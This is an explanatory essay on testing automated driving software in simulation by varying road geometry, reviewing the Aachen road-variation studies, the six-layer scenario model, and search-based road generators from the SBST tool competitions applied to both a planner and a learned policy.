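# Varying the Road Instead of the Traffic When Testing Learned Driving Policies

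## How driving scenarios are described, and how learned policies differ from modular systems

Road variation is a way of testing automated driving software, called the driving function, in simulation. Engineers describe a stretch of road once, have a computer generate many versions of it with different curve radii, lane widths or junction angles, and run the same driving function on each. Most simulation testing instead varies the other road users and keeps the road fixed. Engineers developed road variation on driving functions built from separate parts for perceiving, planning and steering. Many newer driving functions are learned policies, whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from hand-written rules. Whether road variation is a sound way to judge the safety of a learned policy depends partly on how engineers describe the road and partly on the form in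 which the policy receives it.

### Why not simply drive a long way

The obvious way to test an automated car is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far it would have to go. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. To have confidence C that the car is at least this safe, a tester must drive it n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) miles without a death. For the 2013 death rate and 95% confidence, this is 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

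That is the low estimate, since it assumes a perfect record. Estimating the fatality rate of a car about as safe as a human driver to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Wachenfeld and Winner's calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues, 2019) cites their figure of 6.62 billion kilometres for a 50% chance of showing that a system is twice as good as a human driver.

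Fleets have since grown. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so this mileage can be enough to settle the question for injuries. But the evidence is available only after release. Waymo calls it retrospective and judges readiness beforehand by a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results. A developer with a new driving function has no such mileage. The RAND formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which is unlikely while software is still being developed.

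In scenario-based testing, engineers describe the situations that matter for safety, vary them deliberately and run them, mostly in simulation, instead of relying on distance driven. A scenario here is a described situation that unfolds over time. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) follows the standard usage, in which a scenario becomes a test case once someone adds pass and fail criteria.

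### From a sentence to a runnable test

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). The paper proposes keeping three versions of each scenario, called functional, logical and concrete, because experts need to discuss scenarios in ordinary language early in a project, but simulation later requires every detail to be specified numerically.

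A bend from *Simulative Performance Analysis of an AD Function with Road Network Variation* (Becker, Küppers and Eckstein, 2023) illustrates the difference between functional, logical and concrete scenarios. The functional scenario describes in words how a car drives along a straight road with two lanes in each direction, enters a curve and has to reach the far end, with nobody else on the road. The logical scenario turns this description into parameters with ranges or probability distributions. Lane width might be constant at 3.25 metres, while the radius of the curve follows a normal distribution with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. A concrete scenario, the only kind that can be run, has one value for each parameter, such as a lane width of 3.25 metres and a radius of 19.4 metres.

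In an example from Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, a car follows a truck round a motorway bend. Converting this description into parameters turns "bend" into a radius and "follows" into the condition that the truck is further along the lane than the car. A logical scenario can also record that one parameter depends on another, as lane width depends on curve radius. Without that information, a generator may produce combinations of values that do not occur on real roads.

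Neurohr and colleagues put the same idea in mathematical form. A logical scenario has parameters with ranges V₁ to Vₙ, which span a space V₁ × … × Vₙ. A concrete scenario is one point in that space. If both lane width and radius may vary, the space for the bend is a rectangle, and a test campaign covers a set of points inside it. Testers have to infer the results between those points, often by assuming that a slight change in the parameters produces only a slight change in the result. Neurohr and colleagues warn that machine-learning algorithms can break this assumption by misclassifying after minor changes to their input. Testers who sample values according to how often they occur in reality may also miss a rare combination that is dangerous.

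Later authors have added a fourth level, the abstract scenario, which *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) places between the functional and logical levels. Road variation happens between the logical and concrete levels. The scheme has also been used in industry. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that derived logical scenarios for a lane-keeping system from a UN regulation.

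### Where the road sits in a scenario

To vary only the road, an engineer has to define what counts as road. The usual reference is the six-layer model, which Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) extended from motorways to cities in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*.

| Layer | Contents | Within one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Course, linkage and elevation of roads; surface, markings, signs | Constant |
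| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails, street lamps | Constant |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, temporary markings, a fallen tree | Constant |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians and animals, whether moving or standing | Can change |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy surfaces | Can change |
| 6. Digital information | State of traffic lights, messages between vehicles | Can change |

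Scholtes and colleagues compare the layers to a board game, in which layers 1 to 3 are the board and layer 4 holds the pieces. The distinction depends on time, so the same object can belong to different layers. A standing tree belongs to layer 2, a falling tree to layer 4, and a tree that lies across the road for the whole scenario to layer 3. At roadworks, the cones and yellow markings are in layer 3, and the excavator is in layer 4 because it could drive off. Road variation in the strict sense changes layer 1 and keeps layer 4 fixed or empty.

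The common file formats follow the same split. OpenDRIVE files describe the road, and OpenSCENARIO files describe the traffic and the weather. An engineer can therefore swap the road file and keep the rest, with some limits. Becker and colleagues' scripts have to reset the car's starting point and destination for each new map, and connected OpenDRIVE lanes must have the same width where they join.

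Not every test needs all six layers. Scholtes and colleagues point out that a planning function can do without roadside structures and weather, whereas these can interfere with a perception function. A bare road on an empty plane may be enough for a planner that reads a map, but leaving out trees and shadows changes the input to a network that reads camera images.

### Shape and connection

Layer 1 includes both road geometry, which is the measurable shape of a road, and road topology, which is how roads and lanes connect. Writers on road testing often confuse the two. Suppose a side road meets a main road at a right angle. Changing the angle to 45 degrees changes the geometry but not the topology, because a driver leaving the side road can still reach the same two places. Extending the original side road across the main road to make a crossroads changes the topology, because the driver can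 now reach a third place. Closing the left turn would also change the topology, even if every kerb stayed where it was.

Becker and colleagues vary lane width, curve radius, the angle of a T-junction and the distance from its centre at which the turning lanes begin. These are all geometric properties, although Becker and colleagues refer to the influence of "road topology".

Road geometry can be described with numbers, so a logical scenario can easily cover it with parameter ranges. Adding a fourth arm to a junction generally requires a new logical scenario, because the new lanes have parameters of their own. In the terms of Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, this is more like changing a word in the functional description, such as "two-lane" to "three-lane", than drawing another value from a range. Testing a policy on a thousand T-junctions at different angles provides no direct evidence of how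 it would handle roundabouts.

### Four kinds of driving function

Driving functions that replace separate parts with one network are usually called "end-to-end", but the term's meaning varies. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that in its narrowest sense the term means a network that goes directly from sensors to controls. Many current systems carry the label but keep a good deal of internal structure. It helps to think of a range of designs and to ask how each one gets its information about the road.

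In a modular system, separate parts handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and pass defined data to one another. The driving function in the Aachen experiments is modular. It needs an HD map, which is a lane-level map accurate to centimetres, as well as the state of its own vehicle and a list of surrounding objects. In the simulation, an ideal sensor model supplies this information directly, so the experiments don't test perception. A tighter bend reaches the planner as different map coordinates. When something goes wrong, an engineer can look for the part that caused it. According to Guan and colleagues, however, a perception module may score well on detection without helping the planner much, and sensor information gets lost as it passes between modules.

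Developers can also keep the modular arrangement but replace the planner with a trained network. PlanT (2022) takes a list of objects and a route, and ChauffeurNet (2019) takes a rendered top-down image of the scene. Both learned by imitating examples of driving. They still receive a clean description of the road, but no engineer wrote the rule for how fast to take a curve with a 20-metre radius.

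UniAD (2023) is a single network that takes images from several cameras and outputs a planned path, with all its parts trained jointly for that final task. Its intermediate outputs are detected objects, a map of the lanes and predictions of how other road users will move. The network has to infer the road from images rather than being given it. After a failure, an engineer can compare the inferred lanes with the real ones, but a correct lane map does not prove that the plan was based on it. Guan and colleagues warn that joint training allows shortcuts, in which a model relies on its own speed or the route signal and makes too little use of the images.

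Camera-to-steering networks have no such map to inspect. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 network that took a camera image of 30 by 32 units and laser range data, passed them through 29 hidden units and output the curvature of the turn. PilotNet (2016) used a much more modern network, trained on human driving, to steer a car on real roads. Such networks need not represent lane width as a number that an engineer could read.

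Kapse describes modular systems as widespread in industry. As of 2026, the best-documented driverless fleet, Waymo's, combines end-to-end training with visible structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts are trained together, with the training signal passing through all of them, but which also outputs compact representations such as objects and elements of the road graph. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that this model controls Waymo's commercial vehicles and that Tesla's system is also trained end to end. According to Waymo (2026), fast sensor fusion handles real-time control, while a slower vision-language model, trained on images and text, supplies hints in unusual situations.

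In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), however, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that rivals' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. The two positions are compatible if he is using "end-to-end" in the narrow sense. Camera-to-steering networks look more like predecessors of current designs than current designs themselves. Guan and colleagues find that research systems now mostly output a planned path, which a separate controller can follow and a safety check can inspect.

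### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the driving function receives a recording of a real drive. At each moment it proposes a path, and the tester measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The proposal does not affect the next input, because the recording is fixed. In a closed-loop test, a simulator or a real car carries out the proposal, so the next input depends on where the vehicle ends up.

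Suppose a policy steers slightly too little in a bend. In an open-loop test, the car is returned to its recorded position at every step, so the score shows a small, steady error. In a closed-loop test, the car drifts outwards and soon reaches a position that is rare in the training data. The policy may steer even worse there, and the car can leave the road.

Guan and colleagues give further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. An open-loop score penalises a path that is safe but differs from the human's, and it can reward a model that mostly extrapolates from its own speed. Scores that also check for safety predict closed-loop results better than scores based only on distance from the human's path, but the two still sometimes rank systems differently. The NAVSIM benchmark takes an intermediate approach. It scores planned paths on real sensor recordings for safety, progress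 and comfort, while other road users keep to their recorded movements, a limitation that would not matter on an empty road.

A recording contains only the road it was made on, so testers cannot replay a real drive on a road with a different shape. Varying the road therefore requires a simulator that can produce new input for every new road, which in practice means closed-loop testing. Becker and colleagues close the loop by feeding the driving function's steering and acceleration back into the simulator CarMaker. The results then depend on the simulator's vehicle dynamics and on the controller that turns a path into steering. If the driving function works from camera images, the results also depend on the rendering, and a car may leave the lane because of the artificial images rather than the curve.

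## The case for varying the road

Daniel Becker, Lutz Eckstein and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany argue that the shape of the road affects how safely a driving function drives, and that testers have neglected it. This is partly because PEGASUS, the German project that developed much of scenario-based testing, dealt with motorways. In *Generation of Complex Road Networks Using a Simplified Logical Description* (2020), Becker, Ruß and colleagues point out that a motorway is easy to describe because its lanes run in parallel through wide curves. City junctions are much more complicated.

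Motorway curves are also undemanding. A car travelling at speed v round a curve of radius R has a sideways acceleration of a = v²/R. *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (Ponn, Lanz and Diermeyer, 2020) gives a minimum radius of 720 metres for one class of German motorway. At 130 km/h, a car on such a curve has a sideways acceleration of 1.8 m/s², which it would reach at about 22 km/h on a city curve with a radius of 20 metres.

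Testing has since moved into cities. However, according to *Open-Source Tool Based Framework for Automated Performance Evaluation of an AD Function* (Konthala, Becker and Eckstein, 2024), safety research still concentrates on layers 3 to 5 of the six-layer model (temporary changes such as roadworks, other road users and the weather) and has left a gap at layer 1, the road.

Tests on public roads support the premise, at least for systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. Tak, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Relationship between Road Geometry and Automated Driving Safety*, tested automated driving on 2,977 km of South Korean expressways and 77 km of other roads. On expressways the vehicle crossed a lane line once every 264 km, often in sharp curves or where lanes merged. On main city roads, where sharp curves are more common, it did so once every 27 km. *Empirical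 Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) also lists sharp curves among the main causes of lane-keeping failure, along with faded markings and markings that contrast poorly with the road surface.

The clearest figures come from Spain. For *A Bayesian approach to planning support on two-lane rural roads*, López, Moll and colleagues (2026) drove two production cars over 159 km of rural road near Valencia, divided into 33 segments. For each segment, they added up the angles of all the bends and divided by the length. In their model, the share of the distance driven with automation on is above 90% where the road turns through less than 90 degrees per kilometre, and below 25% where it turns through more than 360 degrees, a full circle, per kilometre. They excluded cases where they suspected poor lane markings, so the result mostly reflects the road's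 shape.

Real roads rarely differ in only one respect, though. A tight rural bend may also be narrow or steep. In simulation, a tester can change only the bend's radius. The Aachen group has spent several years building tools to do this.

### From a map of Berlin to a test road

The method starts by measuring real roads so that the generated ones resemble them. Becker, Geller and Eckstein (2022), in *Road Network Variation Based on HD Map Analysis*, analysed 184 square kilometres of Berlin using a commercial HD map from the company HERE. Their program looked for places where roads meet and kept those with three or four arms. If two arms formed an angle between 150 and 210 degrees, it treated them as one continuous road. This process excluded roundabouts and motorway exits and produced 5,131 T-junctions and 1,379 crossings.

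For each junction, the program recorded the angles between the arms, the number and width of the lanes, and the span, which is the distance from the centre to the point where the turning lanes begin. It also calculated how sharply each turning lane bends, since the map does not store this. Several of the histograms were smooth enough to describe with a standard probability distribution. Spans were roughly normally distributed, with a peak at around 7 metres for arms with two or three lanes. The angles at crossings averaged 90.02 degrees.

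Some values reflected the map's data more than the city's actual roads. Lane widths inside junctions averaged 3.66 metres, with a spike at exactly 3.5 metres. German construction guidelines specify that width, but Becker and colleagues suspect that it may also be the map's default for unmeasured lanes. Some turning lanes appeared to have a radius of less than 2 metres, which they attribute to the map storing too few points in tight curves. A tester who sampled such values without checking them would generate unrealistic roads.

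The Berlin histograms also count each junction once, however many cars use it. Esselborn's (2025) dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Porsche, *Framework zur skalierbaren Validierung automatisierter Fahrfunktionen anhand virtueller Testfahrten*, instead generates virtual routes through the real, unaltered road network so that busy roads occur more often. Esselborn used about 290,000 km of these routes in Western Europe to test a cruise control that adapts its speed to the road ahead. Such routes can show how often a driver would have to take over in a given region. They are less useful for finding out which property of the road made the takeover necessary, which is the question the Aachen method addresses.

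The next step is to write a template for the road. OpenDRIVE, the standard road format, is awkward for this because a change in one place requires changes in many others. In the simpler format that Becker, Ruß and colleagues designed, a road is a sequence of straight lines, arcs and spirals. A spiral is a stretch where the curvature (1/R) rises or falls steadily, so a driver can turn the wheel gradually. The engineer gives lengths and radii, and the program calculates where each piece starts and which way it points. To make a junction, the engineer defines a main road and a side road separately and states where they meet, at what angle, and how large the junction is. The program then cuts out the middle and draws the turning lanes. The template for one crossing has 32 lines, and the OpenDRIVE file that the program generates from it has 870.

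In 2022 the group extended the format so that a parameter could be a random variable with a normal or uniform distribution, or a linear function of other parameters. A linear function can, for example, keep the total angle of a bend constant. A curve made of a spiral, an arc and another spiral turns through

Δφ = κ·l₁/2 + κ·l₂ + κ·l₃/2,

where κ is the curvature of the arc and l₁, l₂ and l₃ are the lengths of the three pieces. Suppose the bend has to turn through 90 degrees and each spiral is 10 metres long. With a radius of 20 metres, the arc must be 21.4 metres long. With a radius of 30 metres, it must be 37.1 metres long. A tester who varies "only" the radius has therefore changed the length of the curve as well. This may matter, since Tak and colleagues found few dangerous events in very tight curves that were also very short.

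Finally, scripts convert each generated road into the formats the other programs need. In the 2023 experiments, the simulator CarMaker read one version of the road, and the driving function read another in the form of a lane map. Any discrepancy between the two versions would look like a driving error.

### The 2023 experiments

Becker and colleagues tested their institute's prototype without other traffic, on a road with a single curve and at a T-junction where the car had to turn right. They varied four parameters, one at a time. Each parameter had three sets of values, and they generated ten roads per set, for a total of 120 runs.

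| Parameter varied | Mean of each set | Held constant | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve radius | 12, 20 and 30 m | Lane width 3.25 m | Sideways acceleration and braking scored best on the widest curve |
| Lane width | 3.0, 3.25 and 3.75 m | Curve radius 50 m | Sideways jerk scored worst in the widest lane |
| Junction angle | 45, 90 and 135° | Span 15 m | Sideways scores improved as the angle grew, and braking scores got worse |
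| Junction span | 15, 20 and 30 m | Angle 90° | No clear difference |

Each score is a key performance indicator (KPI) that compares a measurement from the run with a reference value. The reference for sideways acceleration is 3 m/s², from an ISO standard for lane-keeping systems. The reference for sideways jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, is 5 m/s³. A score of 1 or more counts as good. Separately, a run fails if the car hits something, leaves the drivable area or stands still for too long.

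Most of these KPIs measure comfort. A passenger would notice a sideways acceleration of 3.5 m/s², but on a dry road the car would not be close to sliding. A low score is at best an indirect sign of danger, and the table compares scores rather than crashes.

Becker and colleagues say that their evaluation "points out tendencies only", which seems right. The ten roads in a set are nearly the same, since the radius varies by only 0.5 or 1 metre around its mean. Varying one parameter at a time also cannot show whether a narrow lane matters more in a tight curve. The tested roads match the Berlin measurements only loosely, with spans that averaged 15 metres or more, while the most common span in Berlin for arms with two or three lanes was about 7 metres. The average score over these roads therefore does not estimate how well the prototype would do in Berlin.

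The road generator may have affected the junction results too. On ordinary roads it puts spirals between straights and arcs, but inside junctions it joins them directly. Becker, Ruß and colleagues consider this negligible at low speed. However, a car that followed such a lane exactly would have to turn its wheels instantly, so some of the sideways jerk at junctions may come from the lane's shape rather than the prototype's driving.

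At T-junctions, the car sometimes stopped short of its destination or overshot it, which Becker and colleagues attributed to the route planner. This defect appeared regardless of the junction's shape, so finding it didn't require varying the road.

### 1,460 roads

Konthala and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in CARLA, an open-source simulator, with a prototype based on the same Aachen design. They generated 1,460 variants of a curve, a T-junction and a road combining the two, all with one lane in each direction. This time they spaced the values evenly across a range instead of drawing them from normal distributions around a few chosen means. Curve radii ran from 50 to 500 metres and junction angles from 35 to 135 degrees. Scores ran from 0 (very poor) to 1 (good).

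The mean score was 0.816 on the T-junction, 0.737 on the curve and 0.605 on the combined road. Konthala and colleagues attribute the good result on the T-junction to the car's low speed while turning. On the combined road the car crashed many times, especially where curves were sharp and lanes narrow. It also slowed for curves and then accelerated hard, and it oscillated, perhaps because of the transitions between pieces of road.

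Testers would not have predicted this result from the scores on the separate pieces, which makes it useful for planning such tests. The order and mixture of curves may matter as well as their sharpness. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly links steering behaviour to the diversity of the curves on a road. However, the combined road had its own range of lane widths, so the drop to 0.605 does not isolate the effect of combining the pieces.

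On the simple curve, the prototype did much better on right-hand bends, with a mean score of 0.832 compared with 0.665 on left-hand ones. All the right-hand runs succeeded, while six left-hand runs failed. From these failures, Konthala and colleagues derived a critical radius for each lane width, below which the prototype did not complete its task. This radius was about 86 metres for 4.0-metre lanes, 118 metres for 3.75-metre lanes and 177 metres for 3.5-metre lanes.

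These numbers are less precise than they look. If the radii were evenly spaced from 50 metres upwards and every run below the threshold failed, six failures across three lane widths would imply that the tested radii were roughly 40 metres apart. A run also counts as successful only if the car reaches its destination and stops there, so a car can fail without leaving the road.

The thresholds also depend on speed. With a limit of 3 m/s², a car can take a 177-metre curve at 83 km/h. A function that cannot manage this curve at 50 km/h has a serious problem, whereas one that enters it at 110 km/h is failing to slow down. Konthala and colleagues do not report the speed at each failure. In 2023 the earlier version of the prototype drove curves with radii of about 12 metres, and Becker and colleagues mention no failures there, so a 177-metre curve is unlikely to be too tight for the design.

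The two studies had different results for wide lanes. In 2023 sideways jerk was worst in the widest lanes, and Becker and colleagues suggest that a wide lane allows larger deviations, so the car corrects its position more often. In 2024 performance on left-hand curves tended to improve as lanes got wider. The studies used different simulators, and the later result is an average over several KPIs, so jerk could have worsened even though the average improved. The 2023 lanes averaged between 3.0 and 3.75 metres wide, while the 2024 comparison covers 3.5 to 4.0 metres.

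Both effects may be real. Tak and colleagues saw the vehicle touch the lines repeatedly on expressway sections with unusually wide lanes, and saw dangerous events where city lanes were narrow. If there is a best width in between, a study that samples only part of the range will show a trend in one direction or the other. Neither Aachen study settles this, and a tester should not assume that a wider lane makes the test easier.

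### Hard roads and weak driving functions

Konthala and colleagues conclude that road geometry significantly influences the performance of the driving function, and their data reasonably support this for their prototype. The results don't establish that varying the road reveals how good a driving function is. Each study tested a single prototype, with ideal sensor data and a lane map as input, so the scores can be used to compare roads but not driving functions.

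The formula for sideways acceleration shows the difficulty most clearly. At the reference value of 3 m/s², the highest speed on a curve is v = √(3R). The table applies this to the radii from 2023 and adds two imaginary cars, one driving every curve at 5 m/s and the other at 8 m/s. The score here is the reference value divided by the actual acceleration.

| Curve radius | Highest speed within 3 m/s² | Score at 5 m/s | Score at 8 m/s |
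|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 6.0 m/s | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 m | 7.7 m/s | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 30 m | 9.5 m/s | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The slower car never exceeds the limit, yet its score falls by 60% between the widest curve and the tightest, entirely because the road is harder. The faster car is going too fast for two of the three curves, which is a real fault because it could have slowed down. Both cars score better on wider curves, as Becker and colleagues report, so an engineer cannot tell from the trend alone which kind of car was tested. On the 2024 scale, which stops at 1, the slower car would presumably get full marks on every curve, but the faster one would still seem to improve as the road became easier.

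To separate the two explanations, a tester can compare the policy's score with how human drivers do on the same kinds of road. Tak and colleagues sorted Korean expressway sections into 15 groups by shape and compared the automated vehicle's dangerous events with crash rates for ordinary cars. The patterns were mostly similar, which suggests that some roads are hard for anyone. But on one group of uphill roads with sharp curves, people crashed relatively rarely and the automated vehicle often had dangerous events. On a group of downhill roads with sharp curves, which had the highest human crash rate of all, the automated vehicle had none. Only the patterns are comparable, because touching a lane line is much milder than a crash, but a weakness in the automation is most likely where the patterns differ.

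*Examining the effect of road horizontal alignment on the speed* (2020) makes a similar comparison. It takes the speed at which people drive a curve and subtracts the "automated speed", the highest speed an automated car can reach there. A tight curve lowers both speeds, so the difference is a better measure of the automation than either speed alone.

Another option is to run a second driving function on the same roads, as López and colleagues did with a 2018 Audi and a 2022 Volkswagen. They found no statistically significant difference between the two cars, although the newer one did slightly better on the most winding segments. In their data, the road explained far more than the choice of car. The systems' design limits probably account for some of this. Both switch off below 65 km/h, and at that speed a car's lateral acceleration exceeds 3 m/s² on any curve with a radius of less than about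 109 metres. The most winding segment had an average radius of 101 metres, so a system that keeps to both limits has to switch off in such a curve. The curve is outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, so switching off there is not a malfunction.

The Aachen data contain one comparison that largely avoids the problem, between left-hand and right-hand curves, though Konthala and colleagues make little of it. The two are mirror images, but where traffic keeps to the right, a car on a left-hand curve is on the outside of the bend, so its path is slightly wider and, if anything, easier. The left-hand curves in the study also had wider lanes on average, which should have helped, according to the study's results. The prototype still scored 20% lower on them, and all its failures on the simple curve happened there. Road difficulty does not explain this.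 The cause is more likely to be in the planner, the controller or the map conversion, and an engineer could start looking there straight away. This comparison is the best evidence in these studies that varying the road can find a fault.

So far the group has tried only a small part of what its method allows. Apart from the choice of template, the experiments varied only the roads' geometry. None included a roundabout or a four-way crossing, although the road generator can produce both. All the roads were flat, but Tak and colleagues found that curves were most dangerous for the automated vehicle when they also went uphill.

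The results could also be used to decide which roads a vehicle may drive on, a more modest purpose than grading its driving function. Lippert and Winner (2023), in *Capability-Based Routes for Development, Testing and Operation of Safe Automated Vehicles*, separate what a road demands from what a vehicle has proved it can do. Their route planner allows a vehicle onto a stretch of road only if the vehicle's tests cover that road's demands. For example, a vehicle that has passed tests at junction angles from 60 to 120 degrees may use a junction at 85 degrees. If a vehicle fails a test, it stays off roads with those demands, whether the failure came from a hard road or a weak driving function.

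The scheme depends on assumptions about what one test implies for another. For straight approaches to junctions, Lippert and Winner assume that success at a given lane width also covers narrower lanes, because a narrower lane fits inside a wider one. This assumption would have failed for the Aachen prototype on left-hand curves, where its thresholds imply that it could drive a 100-metre bend in a 4-metre lane but not in a 3.5-metre lane.

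## The case that the method carries over to learned policies

The Aachen experiments scored how the car moved and whether it reached its destination, using no data from inside the driving function. An engineer could therefore replace the modular prototype with a learned policy, run it on the same roads and compute the same scores. This is the core of the argument that road variation carries over to learned policies. The road is an input and leaving the lane is observable from outside, so engineers can run the test without access to the policy's internals.

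In one respect, the argument is stronger for learned policies than for modular systems. An engineer can read the rule a modular planner uses to choose its speed in a curve and partly check it without a simulator. A learned policy has no such rule to read, so the engineer has to run the policy on the curve to see what it does.

Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, treat the system under test as a function M from inputs (here, roads) to outputs (recorded drives). A requirement, such as staying in the lane, has a number ρ that is zero if the car breaks the requirement and grows with the margin by which the car meets it. Finding a fault means finding a road t for which ρ(M(t)) = 0. One such road is enough to disprove the claim that the system always stays in its lane, though no number of good runs can prove it. M can be a planner, a neural network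 or anything else, as long as the same road always produces the same drive.

Software-testing researchers have worked this way for years. They search for roads on which the car fails, rather than drawing roads from a distribution as the Aachen group first did.

### How a search finds a bad road

Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, give one of the clearest recipes. Their program codes a road as a list of 50 curvature values. Zero means straight, and positive and negative values bend the road in opposite directions. To draw the road, a program starts at some point with a heading θ and takes one short step of length Δs for each value κ:

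θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + κᵢ·Δs,  xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + Δs·cos θᵢ,  yᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ + Δs·sin θᵢ.

Changing one value alters one bend without changing the shape of the others. If the program stored the road as points on a map instead, moving one point would put a kink in the road.

The program then discards invalid roads, which are those that cross themselves, run off the 200 by 200 metre map or have a curvature above 0.1 (a radius of less than 10 metres). The curvature limit is a matter of choice, since Blattner and colleagues know of no accepted definition of an overly sharp turn. The choice affects the results, because a looser limit lets in bends that no car could take at the test speed.

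In a typical search, a simulator then drives the car along each valid road, and the program scores the drive. The score has to show how close the car came to failing, because a plain pass or fail wouldn't guide the search. Frenetic, a tool from 2021, uses the distance between the car and the edge of the road. Blattner and colleagues object that good drivers move to the outside of a bend before turning in, so a correct drive can look like a near failure. Their search runs no simulations and instead scores each road by summing a network's predictions of where the car would leave its lane. They trained the network on 12,561 stretches of road from earlier simulated drives. In its validation data, the network recognised 52% of the failure points and correctly classified 96% of the other points as non-failures.

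Finally, the program keeps the roads with the worst scores and makes new ones from them. It can exchange the ends of two roads, swap two stretches within a road, or insert a new bend by overwriting a few neighbouring curvature values with a random one. Selecting on score alone tends to fill the search with copies of one bad road, so Blattner and colleagues also select for roads that are unlike the rest.

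Blattner and colleagues simulated the resulting 1,174 roads only after the search. The simulator's built-in driving function failed on about 64% of the drives, or about 509 failures in two hours. Frenetic had produced 20 to 25 failures with the same time budget in the 2021 competition, but they took that figure from the competition report and did not rerun Frenetic. Many of their roads also closely resembled roads in the training data. By their criterion for duplicates, only about 300 of the 1,174 were new, so part of the high failure rate comes from rediscovering roads already known to cause failures.

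Other tools use variations of the same loop. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Khatiri, Birchler and colleagues, 2021) describes AsFault, which refines its roads with a genetic algorithm until the car drives out of its lane, then reports the stretch of road where this happened. AmbieGen, described in *AmbieGen tool at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh, 2022), uses a genetic algorithm with two objectives, the severity of the failure and the variety of the roads. Frenetic changes failing roads in ways likely to cause another failure, for example by mirroring them. A tester could also compare a road with its mirror image to look for a difference between left-hand and right-hand bends, like the one that exposed a fault in the Aachen prototype.

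WOGAN replaces the genetic algorithm with neural networks. As Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022) explain in *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition*, it uses the first fifth of its simulation budget on random roads. It then trains one network to generate roads like those where the car has left its lane the furthest, and another to predict how far the car will leave its lane on a new road. WOGAN simulates the candidate with the largest predicted departure, adds the result to the training data and retrains both networks. According to Peltomäki and Porres, testers can keep the generator after the search ends and draw new roads from it, or retrain it when the system changes. This would suit learned policies because developers retrain them often.

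### The same search against a planner and a network

The builders of these tools have competed every year since 2021. The first competition tested only BeamNG.AI, the driving function that comes with the BeamNG.tech simulator (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021, *SBST Tool Competition 2021*). The 2022 competition is the most useful for judging whether the method carries over to learned policies, because it added one. The organisers ran six tools ten times against each driving function, with two hours of simulated driving per run (Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2022, *SBST Tool Competition 2022*).

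BeamNG.AI starts with the geometry of the whole road and calculates the fastest path the speed limit allows while keeping the car in its lane as far as possible. DAVE-2, an eight-layer network of the same family as PilotNet, maps camera images to steering. The organisers trained it on simulator images paired with BeamNG.AI's steering while BeamNG.AI drove along the middle of the lane. The tools needed no redesign for DAVE-2 because they exchanged only a road and a recorded drive with either driving function.

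The table gives the mean number of failures per run for 2022 and 2024. In 2024, Biagiola and Klikovits ran three road generators, CRAG, OptAngle and AmbieGenVAE (a successor to AmbieGen), six times each for three hours per run (*SBFT Tool Competition 2024*).

| Edition and tool | Failures of BeamNG.AI | Failures of DAVE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, WOGAN | 330.3 | 3.1 |
| 2022, AmbieGen | 90.4 | 15.3 |
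| 2024, OptAngle | 167.2 | 3.0 |
| 2024, AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 2.3 |
| 2024, CRAG | 41.2 | 16.8 |

Searches that treated the driving function as a closed box found failures in a learned policy as well as in a planner. These results, now several years old, support the central claim. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Klikovits and colleagues, 2023) also used both driving functions.

The table does not show that DAVE-2 drives better. BeamNG.AI could drive at up to 70 km/h and failed only when more than 85% of the car was outside its lane. DAVE-2 was limited to 35 km/h in 2022 and 25 km/h in 2024, and failed as soon as more than 10% of the car was outside, which may be little more than a wheel over the line. Gambi and colleagues chose the stricter criterion because a slow car is harder to force off the road.

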